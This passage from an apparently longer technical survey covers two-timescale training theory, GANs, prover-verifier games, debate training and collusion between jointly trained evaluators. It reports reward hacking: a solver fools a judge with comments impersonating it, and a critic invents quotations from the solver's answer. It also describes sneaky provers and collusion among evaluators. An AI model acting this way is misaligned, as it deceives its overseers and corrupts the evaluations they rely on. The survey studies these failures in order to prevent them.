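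Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, reversed the speeds. A fast actor has time to find the best action under the current estimates, and the slow critic then takes a small step towards the value of that action. This approximates value iteration, which updates the values directly without first evaluating a fixed policy. They proved that when the method stores a separate number for every state, the values come within any chosen distance of the optimum if the actor's parameters have a wide enough range. In simulations, some with 10,000 states, the reversed method performed about as well as the usual one. The ratio of the step sizes can grow slowly. In one of their schedules, it rises with the logarithm of $n$, reaching about 14 after a million steps.

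*Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) extended the reversed method to critics that estimate values from features of a state. Its bound on the number of samples needed to bring the critic's mean squared error below $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-2}$, compared with $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ for an earlier analysis of the usual order. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by about 100 instead of 316. Panda and Bhatnagar note that methods whose actor and critic learn at equal speeds also reach $\epsilon^{-2}$, but without a proof that the parameters converge with probability 1.

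Either the actor or the critic can be the faster learner, because each has a stable point to settle at while the other is held fixed. This isn't true of every pair of learners.

### The adversarial-network result

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which makes images from random numbers, with a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Heusel and colleagues applied Borkar's theorem to this pair, with the discriminator as the fast learner. Because neural networks rarely have a single resting point that attracts from everywhere, Heusel and colleagues used a later version of the theorem that needs only local attractors, provided that training eventually stays in the region each one attracts. When the two networks learn at equal speeds, the results they review guarantee only that training keeps returning to some neighbourhood of the solution, and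 that neighbourhood can be very large.

The experiments used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure image quality. It compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a pretrained network, and lower scores are better. With DCGAN, an early image model, separate learning rates improved the best score from 21.4 to 12.5 on face photographs and from 70.4 to 57.5 on bedrooms. On those two datasets, all the runs with a single rate eventually diverged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of everyday objects, the best score improved only from 37.7 to 36.9.

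The experiments fit the theorem less closely than the paper's title suggests. In the face-photograph runs, the *generator's* learning rate was 50 times the discriminator's. Heusel and colleagues answer that how much one network disturbs the other also depends on the loss, the architecture and the size of the gradients. That is a fair point, but it means nobody can check the speed condition from the two learning rates alone. The results are better evidence for tuning the rates separately than for the theorem's particular conditions.

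### A habit that only a fast enough judge can correct

Let $a$ be a habit of a rubric generator, such as giving more points for length than people would, and let $b$ be the judge's correction. Suppose the habit reinforces itself, because rubrics that favour length lead to longer answers and the generator then trains on those answers. A simple version, with primes for rates of change, is

$$a' = a + b, \qquad b' = \tau(-a - 0.5\,b)$$

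The correction grows in the direction opposite to the habit and fades when there is nothing to correct. The number $\tau$ is the judge's learning speed divided by the generator's.

At $\tau = 1$ the correction arrives too late. The habit keeps growing while the correction builds up, and the correction then pushes it too far the other way. Each cycle is about 11 times as large as the last. The pair's growth rates are the eigenvalues of the two equations' coefficient matrix, which has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(-\tau, -\tau/2)$. Their sum is $1 - \tau/2$ and their product is $\tau/2$. Disturbances die out only when both eigenvalues have negative real parts, which requires $\tau > 2$.

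| $\tau$ | Growth rates | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 \pm 0.66i$ | Spirals outwards, doubling every 2.8 units of time |
| 2 | $\pm i$ | Cycles at a constant size |
| 4 | $-0.5 \pm 1.32i$ | Spirals inwards, halving every 1.4 units of time |
| 20 | $-1.30$ and $-7.70$ | Settles without cycling |

The two-clock argument gives the same answer for a very fast judge. With $a$ held still, $b$ settles at $-2a$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $a' = -a$, so the habit decays. Making the rubric generator the fast part never works, however large the difference in speed. With $b$ held still, $a$ moves away from its only resting point, $-b$, so the fast part has no stable resting point and the fourth assumption fails.

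These equations form one half of an example in Fiez and Ratliff (2020), *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. The components play a zero-sum game in which $a$ minimises the loss $-\tfrac12 a^2 - ab - \tfrac14 b^2$ and $b$ maximises it. If $b$ is fixed at 0, moving $a$ away from 0 lowers the loss. But when $b$ responds with $-2a$, the loss becomes $\tfrac12 a^2$, which is lowest at $a = 0$. The origin is therefore a strict local minmax equilibrium, meaning that the leader ($a$) is at a minimum after allowing for the best response of the follower ($b$).

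Fiez and Ratliff proved that, apart from degenerate cases, a fixed point of a zero-sum game is stable at every speed ratio above some finite $\tau^*$ if and only if it is an equilibrium of this kind. The ratio therefore doesn't have to grow to infinity near such a point. They also showed how to calculate the threshold, which is exactly 2 here. Fixed points that are stable at equal speeds but are not equilibria of this kind become unstable above some finite ratio, which is also 2 in another of their examples. Changing the speeds can therefore change which fixed points training can reach, as well as how quickly it reaches them.

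Heusel and colleagues describe the limit of GAN training as a local Nash equilibrium, where neither component can lower its own loss by a small move alone. The habit example shows that their theorem's stability conditions don't guarantee this. It meets those conditions and converges to zero when the judge learns fast, yet the rubric generator could still lower its loss there by moving alone. If a developer froze the judge once the pair had settled and kept training the rubric generator, any small remaining habit would start to grow again.

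Fiez and Ratliff's guarantee covers only zero-sum games. A rubric generator and a judge that both earn reward from the same human label are not opponents in that sense, and their rewards may differ in other ways too. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, note that in games generally, changing the learning rates can make a stable equilibrium unstable or the reverse. The linear condition that Vidyasagar uses doesn't depend on the type of game. Near a fixed point, write the two equations as

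$$\theta' = A_{11}\theta + A_{12}\omega, \qquad \omega' = \tau(A_{21}\theta + A_{22}\omega)$$

The pair is stable for all large enough $\tau$ if all eigenvalues of $A_{22}$ and $A_{11} - A_{12}A_{22}^{-1}A_{21}$ have negative real parts. The matrix $A_{22}$ describes the judge with the rubric generator held fixed, and the other expression describes the rubric generator once the judge has settled. In the habit example they equal $-0.5$ and $-1$.

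### Do a rubric generator and a judge meet the assumptions?

The assumption of a single resting point is probably the hardest to meet. Two judges can fit the training labels equally well and still disagree about new answers. One might check the reasoning while the other favours longer answers, and a rubric generator would learn different things from each. It does little harm if judges with different weights give identical verdicts, because the rubric generator's reward depends on the verdicts and not on the weights.

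Panda and Bhatnagar allow the fast part to have several resting points. They replace the slow equation with a differential inclusion, which gives a set of possible directions at each point instead of one. The slow part still converges to an attractor of that inclusion, but the attractor may contain many settings, and the proof does not show which one a particular run will reach.

The best judge may also change abruptly as the rubrics change slowly. Suppose the judge $\omega$ learns according to $\omega' = \omega - \omega^3 + \theta$, where $\theta$ represents the rubrics. When $\theta$ is near 0, there are two stable judges, near $-1$ and $1$. If $\theta$ rises slowly past about 0.38, the lower one disappears and the judge jumps from about $-0.58$ to 1.15. It does not jump back until $\theta$ falls below about $-0.38$. Slowing the rubric generator does not prevent these jumps, and two runs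 with the same current rubrics can have different judges because their histories differ.

Two judges trained only to agree with each other are an extreme case, because they can settle at any point where they agree. With the unit noise of the two-judge model, $w = 1$ and steps of $1/n$, the gap between them shrinks to zero and their mean error settles at a random value with a standard deviation of about 0.91. Shrinking the steps stops the judges from wandering but doesn't bring them back to the human signal. If the judges share a push towards leniency, their mean error never settles, because the steps add up to infinity and the total effect of the push grows without limit.

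**Constant step sizes.** A training run with constant learning rates has a fixed speed ratio, so it can't meet the second assumption. Convergence near a fixed point then depends on whether each combined update of both learners shrinks small displacements. In the habit example, with simultaneous updates and a step of 0.1 for the rubric generator, this happens only when the speed ratio $\tau$ is between about 2.2 and 44. Below that range, the habit grows faster than it is corrected. Above it, the judge overshoots at every step, so a larger speed ratio is not always safer.

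Noise also persists when the step size doesn't shrink. With the habit held at zero and unit noise, the judge's correction fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.32 at a step size of 0.1 and about 0.10 at a step size of 0.01. Heusel and colleagues extended their argument to Adam, an optimiser that averages past gradients, but their proof needs Adam's averaging constants to change on a particular schedule during training, whereas ordinary Adam keeps them fixed.

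The theorem doesn't give the number of updates needed for convergence, so a short training run may end before reaching it. With steps of $1/n$, the slow learner's step sizes add up to about 7.5 over the first 1,000 updates, but only 0.7 over the next 1,000. Vidyasagar proved that, with unbiased noise of bounded variance, the mean squared error falls almost as fast as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, an improvement on the earlier rate of $t^{-2/3}$. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as many steps at a rate of $1/t$, compared with 1,000 times as many at the older rate. Both figures describe the long run, and the proof assumes a system that returns to its resting point exponentially fast from any starting point.

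**Bounded parameters.** Borkar assumed that the parameters stay bounded. In 2017, *A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes*, by Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar, gave the first conditions that guarantee this. Their method divides both the parameters and the updates by the same large number to examine how the updates behave very far from the origin. If the rescaled equations pull everything back to zero, the parameters can't escape to infinity.

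Gradient clipping caps the size of each update, so training that uses it fails this test. A capped update divided by an ever larger number tends to zero, which leaves no pull. Vidyasagar proves boundedness in a different way, but that result also needs a pull that grows in proportion to distance. Weight decay can supply one by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step. But it pulls the judge toward small weights, so it can keep the judge bounded without making it accurate.

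Successive training batches often resemble one another, so the noise in training is often dependent too. Mahadevan and colleagues proved in 2026 that the parameters of both learners stay bounded and converge even when the noise comes from a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each item depends on the one before. Earlier proofs for this kind of data either assumed boundedness, restricted how the learners could influence each other, or forced the parameters back into a fixed region whenever they left it. Mahadevan and colleagues first show that the size of the fast learner's parameters never exceeds a constant multiple of the largest size the slow learner's parameters have reached so far, plus a constant. They then show that the slow learner's parameters are bounded too.

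The theorem suits a judge that trains on a stream of examples from a fixed source. It is less suited to a judge that trains on the current rubric generator's output, because it assumes a chain with a single long-run distribution, and the rubric generator changes the distribution as it learns. An older theorem by Karmakar and Bhatnagar, which Heusel and colleagues restate, lets the parameters influence the data but assumes they stay bounded. Training a rubric generator and judge jointly requires a theorem that allows this influence without assuming boundedness.

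**Shared weights.** If one network plays both roles, every fast update to the judge also moves the rubric generator, which is then no longer slow. Suppose a fraction $k$ of the judge's update carries over to the habit:

$$a' = a + b + k\tau(-a - 0.5\,b)$$

The condition for stability becomes $\tau(0.5 + k) > 1$. If $k = 0.5$, learning to penalise the habit as a judge also weakens it in the rubric generator, and any ratio $\tau$ above 1 is stable. If $k = -0.25$, the ratio must exceed 4. If $k$ is $-0.5$ or below, no ratio is stable. Sharing weights can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the two roles need similar changes. A developer can't tell which by comparing learning rates.

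### Human feedback as a problem with two levels

The policy's answers determine which comparisons people can label, and the reward model trained on those labels determines the next policy. Bilevel analyses of learning from human feedback put both dependencies into one problem:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; L(\varphi, \pi_\varphi), \qquad \pi_\varphi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\varphi] - \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

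The lower level trains a policy $\pi$ on the reward model $r_\varphi$, with a KL penalty of weight $\rho$. The upper level measures how badly the reward model predicts people's preferences between the policy's answers. The policy is the fast follower and the reward model is the slow leader, the opposite of the usual arrangement in actor-critic learning.

The gradient of the upper level has two parts:

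$$\frac{dL}{d\varphi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} + \left(\frac{\partial \pi_\varphi}{\partial \varphi}\right)^{\!\mathsf T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi}$$

The term with $\partial \pi_\varphi/\partial\varphi$ accounts for how changing the reward model changes the answers people will compare. Training on a fixed set of comparisons leaves this term out. A reward model can then predict the old comparisons better while steering the policy towards answers it scores inaccurately.

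The KL penalty helps with the assumption of a single resting point. For a given reward model, the best policy is

$$\pi_\varphi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_\varphi(y)/\rho}$$

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\rho = 0.5$, then the better-scoring answer gets a probability of 0.88. Only one probability distribution is a solution, but many settings of a network's weights may produce it, and a limited network may not be able to produce it.

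Convergence proofs for bilevel methods typically show that the gradient of the upper-level loss shrinks to zero at a stated rate, so the end point is stationary but not necessarily the best one available. The proofs usually assume smooth losses and a lower level whose solution the algorithm can track closely. They also need an upper-level loss that reflects people's preferences about the current policy's answers. In practice this is the costly part, because it requires new labels as the policy changes. A rubric generator and a judge that train only on each other's output have no such loss to minimise.

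### Where the pair settles

Convergence theory can show that training will settle, but the objective determines whether it settles on the human signal. Suppose the judge's training set happens to contain too many long answers among the preferred ones, which adds a small constant to its update:

$$a' = a + b, \qquad b' = \tau(-a - 0.5\,b + 0.05)$$

The growth rates are the same as before, so the pair still converges whenever $\tau > 2$. It now settles at $a = 0.1$ and $b = -0.1$, with the habit twice the size of the bias in the data. The habit stays at 0.1 even if the judge learns ten or a hundred times faster.

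Actor-critic theory can give stronger guarantees because the environment assigns costs by a rule that neither the actor nor the critic can change. When the actor is fixed, those costs determine the values the critic converges to. A judge has a comparable reference only if its reward includes one. In this example, removing the habit requires correcting the data that produced the 0.05.

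## Components trained against each other

Two components rewarded for agreeing can both score well by making the same mistake. Opposite rewards prevent this, because one component's gain is the other's loss. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network, whose training problems explain much of what happens when developers train provers, critics and reward models against a policy.

### The adversarial objective

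Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real, and the generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x))$. If an image is three times as likely under the real data as under the generator, the discriminator outputs 0.75. With this discriminator, the objective equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Against this discriminator, the generator can therefore improve only by bringing its distribution of images closer to the real one.

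The convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and that the generator can adjust its distribution directly instead of through a network's weights. Neither assumption holds in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per generator step because this required the least computation, and they warned that a generator trained too long without updates to the discriminator collapses to producing only a few images.

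Pfau and Vinyals (2016) asked in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* why a GAN's generator and discriminator work against each other when an actor and a critic usually cooperate. In both pairs, only the second model sees outside information, and the first learns entirely through the second. To compare them, the paper describes an actor that generates an image. The environment then shows either that image or a real one at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real. Nothing the actor generates can change the reward. The critic can't learn this from examples, so it assigns value to whatever features real images have. The actor copies those features, so they stop predicting reward and the critic lowers their value.

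By this reasoning, a judge that trains on fresh human labels for the policy's answers is closer to an ordinary critic, because a better answer earns a better label. The discriminator in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* is adversarial, because it learns only to tell a teacher's answers from a student's. That paper uses a pool of old samples as a remedy, but this may not work everywhere. Pfau and Vinyals tried a similar pool and could not get correct images even for simple distributions.

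### A game with one parameter on each side

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to two numbers, in an example they call the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0, and the generator puts all its output at the point $\theta$. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score means "more likely fake". With $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$, the generator lowers $f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$ and the discriminator raises it:

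$$\theta' = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \psi' = \theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1 and $\psi$ at 0. The output lies to the right of the data, so the discriminator's slope $\psi$ grows and pushes the generator left. When $\theta$ reaches 0 the generator is perfect, but the slope is steepest there and pushes the generator past the data. The slope begins to fall only after that. Multiplying the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\psi$ and adding them gives zero, so $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant and the pair circles forever.

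Near the centre, $f'$ is about 1/2, so this is the game of the two opposing judges with $c = 1/2$. Simultaneous steps again spiral outwards, and alternating steps cycle. Making the discriminator learn faster doesn't help, as Mescheder and colleagues confirmed by experiment. As long as $\theta$ is not 0, a steeper slope always scores better, so the discriminator has no resting point and the theorem that Heusel and colleagues used does not apply. Close to the centre, a discriminator that learns $\tau$ times as fast gives eigenvalues of $\pm 0.5\sqrt{\tau}\,i$, so the cycle remains but runs faster.

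A gradient penalty does make the pair converge. It charges the discriminator for having a steep slope, here through a cost of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, which adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's update. The eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm 0.5i$ | Circles |
| 0.5 | $-0.25 \pm 0.43i$ | Spirals inwards |
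| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | Settles fastest, without rotation |
| 4 | $-0.06$ and $-3.94$ | Settles slowly |

Only the penalty pushes the discriminator to become flat once the generator matches the data. The penalty contains no information about where the data are. If the real data were at 3, the pair would settle at $\theta = 3$.

For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved that a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real images, or at generated ones, makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution. Later work showed that this condition matters. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues trained on a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image. Training diverged early with a penalty at real images only, but was stable with penalties at both real and generated images. Their explanation is that generated images are far from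 real ones early in training, so flattening the discriminator around real images leaves it unconstrained around the generated ones.

Huang and colleagues also scored each generated image relative to a real one instead of on its own. With both penalties, this version produced all 1,000 kinds of image, while the standard objective produced only 693. They then dropped most of the improvised tricks that earlier systems had relied on and still beat StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, on face photographs. The penalty and the comparison with real examples are the parts of this history most relevant to evaluators. A judge that reads text can't easily use the penalty, because words don't vary continuously, but it can have the same weakness, since training it only on human-written examples leaves its scores for the policy's own answers unconstrained.

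### Provers and verifiers

In a prover–verifier game, a strong but untrusted prover writes an argument, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the verifier earns reward for the correct verdict, and the prover earns reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. The goal is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

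Whether the game leads there depends on who commits to a strategy first, and on whether the verifier sees the problem before committing. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight orders:

| Order of play | Does the game have the desired equilibrium? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes, and no others | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes, and no others | Nothing |
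| Both together, then the problem | Yes, but also bad ones | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither can fix this alone |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | The prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing |
| The four orders in which the verifier sees the problem before committing | No | The verifier outputs that problem's answer and checks nothing |

A verifier that commits to a rule first has to allow for the prover's best response. The prover would find any false argument that could fool the verifier, so the verifier does better with a rule that cannot be fooled. In terms of learning speeds, the verifier is the leader and learns more slowly than the prover, which follows it.

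In their experiments, Anil and colleagues used ordinary alternating updates instead of that order, because working out how a prover will respond takes a lot of compute. On one task, they used five verifier updates per prover update. After training, they froze the verifier and continued to optimise the prover against it, to test whether the verifier would have held up as a leader. On two small tasks, the verifier still rejected essentially every false claim.

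A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim in the same test, even though it had trained on correct labels. (The tables list this result as a precision of zero, but the verifier also accepted every true claim, so the figure must be the share of false claims it rejected, as described in the captions.) The prover had always argued for the right answer during training, so the verifier could label claims correctly without checking the argument. A verifier can therefore reach high training accuracy by learning only to accept whatever the prover argues for.

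In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models. They alternately trained a verifier and a prover on school mathematics problems with known answers, prompting the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover's arguments became easier to check, but its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

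Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this cost by splitting the prover in two. A solver trains for correctness alone and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites its solutions in a form that a verifier can check, and earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. The same translator also plays a sneaky role, in which it sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one. Training goes in rounds:

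1. The verifier trains on arguments from the untrained translator.
2. A translator, restarted from its base model, trains against that verifier in both roles.
3. A verifier, also restarted from its base model, trains on arguments from every translator so far. Each round's arguments get twice the weight of the previous round's.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

After two rounds of translator training, the newest arguments make up 57% of the verifier's mixture, and the two older sets make up 29% and 14%. Restarting keeps the weights from carrying habits from round to round, while the stored arguments keep earlier tricks in the training data. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false arguments in the second round, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust.

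Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in the older way. Kim and Lee note that their version of the older method did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its lower accuracy. They also ran no test with human readers, so the result is better evidence that accuracy was preserved than that people could check the arguments. Their theorem, like that of Anil and colleagues, concerns an equilibrium with the verifier as leader. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, caution that such equilibria are hard to reach through training because they involve the worst case over all possible provers.

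### A reward model that trains alongside a video generator

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the adversarial idea to a learned reward. Its generator makes a video by removing noise in steps, and its reward model scores the compressed, partly denoised video without decoding it into images. The reward model takes the generator's internal features as input through a small added network, the reward head.

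They first trained the generator against a frozen reward model, while continuing its ordinary training on real videos:

| Generator step | Mean score, real videos | Mean score, generated videos | Gap | Generated videos with clear motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 0.115 | 68% |
| 500 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 0.199 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 0.241 | 28% |

The generator began producing outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model gave nearly all of them high scores. Without the ordinary training on real videos, the output blurred within about 15 steps and collapsed by step 100.

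CORE updates the reward head 5 to 10 times for every generator step, each time on newly generated videos. Let $\hat{x}$ be a generated video, $x^+$ a real video that people preferred for the same prompt, and $x^-$ a real video they liked less. With $\ell$ for the raw score and $\text{softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u)$, the head minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{softplus}(\ell(\hat{x}) - \ell(x^+))] + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\text{softplus}(\ell(x^-) - \ell(x^+))]$$

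The first term trains the head to rank preferred real videos above generated ones. On its own, this term would let the head rely on any sign that a video is real, such as the absence of an artefact too faint for viewers to notice. The second term uses only real videos, so the head has to learn something about quality to reduce that term.

The generator gets a reward for raising its score only until the score matches that of the preferred real video. A further term pulls its internal features towards those of that video, and the generator also continues its ordinary training on real videos.

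These limits on the generator mattered as much as the human preferences. In another version, Su and colleagues co-trained the reward model but gave the generator a fixed target score of 0.9 and no pull towards real features. The share of videos with clear motion first rose to 84% or 90%, depending on the learning rate, then fell to between 17% and 19%. Scores for consistency between frames rose as motion fell, because a nearly still video is very consistent. Updating the reward model on data that included real preferences did not prevent the loss of motion.

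Under CORE, the gap between generated and real scores stayed near zero throughout. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward model that couldn't distinguish real from generated video would produce the same result. The head scored both at around 0.55 because it could barely tell them apart, and the generator's loss stops driving changes once the gap closes. The independent video measures are more informative. Su and colleagues report an average of 84.1 over six of them for CORE, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. But the two individual runs they list with the full method average 81.0 and 81.4. The evidence that CORE avoids collapse over a few hundred steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos.

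### Debate with a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that keeps the judge fixed and trains an opponent for the policy instead. A solver writes an answer to a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's is $1-r$. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both solver and critic and learns from both roles, while the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The experiment uses the problems' correct answers only to measure the outcome.

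Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. These comments appeared in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete, and the solver's reward kept rising as accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
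|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. The two-point difference comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, and Kenton and colleagues say their statistics overstate its certainty. They consider the absence of a decline more important, since a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

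The win rate can stay steady even while both players keep changing strategy, so the researchers also tested for cycling by matching each player against slightly older and newer versions of its opponent. Both players improved early on, but after about 40% of training neither showed consistent gains. Cycling would probably have produced repeated wins over slightly older opponents with no rise in accuracy.

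This stability depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and won on almost every prompt, because the judge favoured length. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's account of the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, the critic used capital letters and talked of catastrophic flaws. A prompt telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because attacking them earned it more reward. Replacing the trained critic with a frozen one removed the benefit, and so did allowing draws.

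### When opposition rules out collusion

Components collude when they raise one another's training reward through a pattern that doesn't serve the human signal. If two rewards always add up to 1, no change in behaviour can raise both, so that pair can't collude in this sense. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe this protection as local, because any small change in the critic that helps the solver lowers the critic's reward. The protection therefore depends on both players trying to win. They warn that models already misaligned before training could easily cooperate to fool the judge.

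The protection also fails when the rewards don't add up to a constant. If a draw gave each side 0.6, both would gain by drawing every time. A judge that was trained during the debate and rewarded for agreeing with the critic would share an incentive with the critic, even though the solver and the critic would remain opponents. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by freezing the judge, but a frozen judge keeps its blind spots.

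A constant sum also doesn't make the verdicts correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a right answer earns the solver 0.6 more on average than a wrong one. The critic then learns a bluff that cuts both acceptance rates to a third of what they were, or 30% and 10%. The solver's and critic's rewards still add up to 1 on every prompt, but a right answer now earns the solver only 0.2 more. If the bluff always worked, the solver would gain nothing by being right.

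Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solver's answer, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, but did not help with the stronger judge.

Training can also keep components honest without making them opponents. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) train a searcher that gathers documents and a generator that answers from them or abstains. The searcher earns reward only if the generator answers and an outside check finds the evidence sufficient. Without that check, the searcher could earn full reward for poor evidence whenever the generator answered. The main danger they found was that the generator would abstain too often, because abstaining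 on bad evidence earns reward more easily than answering correctly from good evidence. To counter this, they mixed irrelevant documents into sufficient evidence, so that the generator learned to answer despite them.

Their check compares text with known answers, which open-ended tasks lack. Training by debate needs no such answers, but the evidence for it so far comes from mathematics, where a judge can in principle work out who is right. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder on subjective questions to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

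## What collusion between evaluators is, and when training produces it

Most evaluator pipelines don't have opposed rewards to protect against collusion. A rubric generator and a judge usually earn reward together, and much of what they learn from each other is useful. A definition of collusion has to distinguish this useful cooperation from cooperation that only raises reward.

### A definition that developers can test

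Let $a$ and $b$ be the behaviour of two components, and let $R_1(a,b)$ and $R_2(a,b)$ be their training rewards. Let $H(a,b)$ measure how well their verdicts separate good answers from bad ones, on fresh answers with fresh human labels. For right-or-wrong verdicts, $H$ can be the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Verdicts that are 80% accurate on both kinds of answer have $H = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, while a judge that accepts everything has $H = 1 - 1 = 0$.

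A change from $(a,b)$ to $(a',b')$ is collusive if it meets three conditions:

1. Both rewards rise.
2. $H$ does not rise.
3. Each component would lose reward if its partner went back to its old behaviour, so $R_1(a',b) < R_1(a',b')$ and $R_2(a,b') < R_2(a',b')$.

The last condition separates collusion from the exploitation of a frozen reward model, where only the policy changes. None of the conditions mentions intention.

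Suppose two judges both learn to notice when a proof divides by zero. They agree more often and their rewards rise, but $H$ rises too, so this is not collusion. A developer who plotted only their agreement could not distinguish this improvement from collusion.

A bias that two judges share may or may not come from collusion. Two judges built from the same pretrained model may both overrate long answers before joint training starts, which isn't collusion because joint training hasn't changed either judge. If training then rewards agreement, and both judges rely more on length because it is easy to agree on, the extra reliance is collusive. To measure this increase, a developer needs copies of both judges saved before joint training. A better reward can prevent the increase but may leave the original bias in place.

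A rubric that works well only with its own judge suggests specialisation rather than collusion if it improves that judge's accuracy on labels from outside the training loop. *EvoLM* compared its trained rubric generator with the same base model prompted to write rubrics. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with such outside labels, the trained rubrics raised accuracy by 19.8 points with the judge used in training and by 22.7 points with a larger judge from the same family. With judges from two other families, accuracy changed by +3.4 and −1.4 points. The trained rubrics suit one family of judges far better than the others, but they help judges in that family separate good answers from bad ones. Under collusion, the training reward would rise with no gain on outside labels, even with the generator's own judge.

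The answer can also depend on what people want from each part. If they read the rubric to check the verdict, a rubric that signals the verdict through an arbitrary code doesn't help them, even if the verdict is right. $H$ then has to include a measure of whether the verdict is actually based on the rubric's criteria.

### The argument that joint training leads to collusion

The argument has four premises:

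1. A component's reward depends on its partner's output.
2. Some pattern of behaviour raises that reward without serving the human signal.
3. The models can produce that pattern.
4. Optimisation reaches it.

Joint training almost by definition makes each model depend on its partner, but the strength of that dependence varies. In the system of Xu and colleagues, a human preference label enters both rewards. For labelled pairs, the partner largely just passes on the human signal, since the two components can earn full reward only by reaching the verdicts people gave. This is less true where labels are few. EvoLM uses no human labels in training. One of its methods treats the policy's later answers as better than its earlier ones, and rewards the rubric generator when the judge scores the later answers higher. If answers grew longer during training, the generator would earn reward for a rubric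 favouring length, and the policy would then earn reward for writing still longer answers.

EvoLM also shows how easily the kind of pattern collusion requires can exist. In another of its methods, the policy writes one answer after reading a rubric and one without it, and training treats the first as better. The rubric could ask for something pointless, such as exactly three examples. The first answer would include them and the second probably would not, so the judge would score the first higher. But useful criteria earn reward in the same way, so training need not choose pointless ones. The results support this. A generator trained only on pairs of this kind scored 48.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 26.2% for the prompted model.

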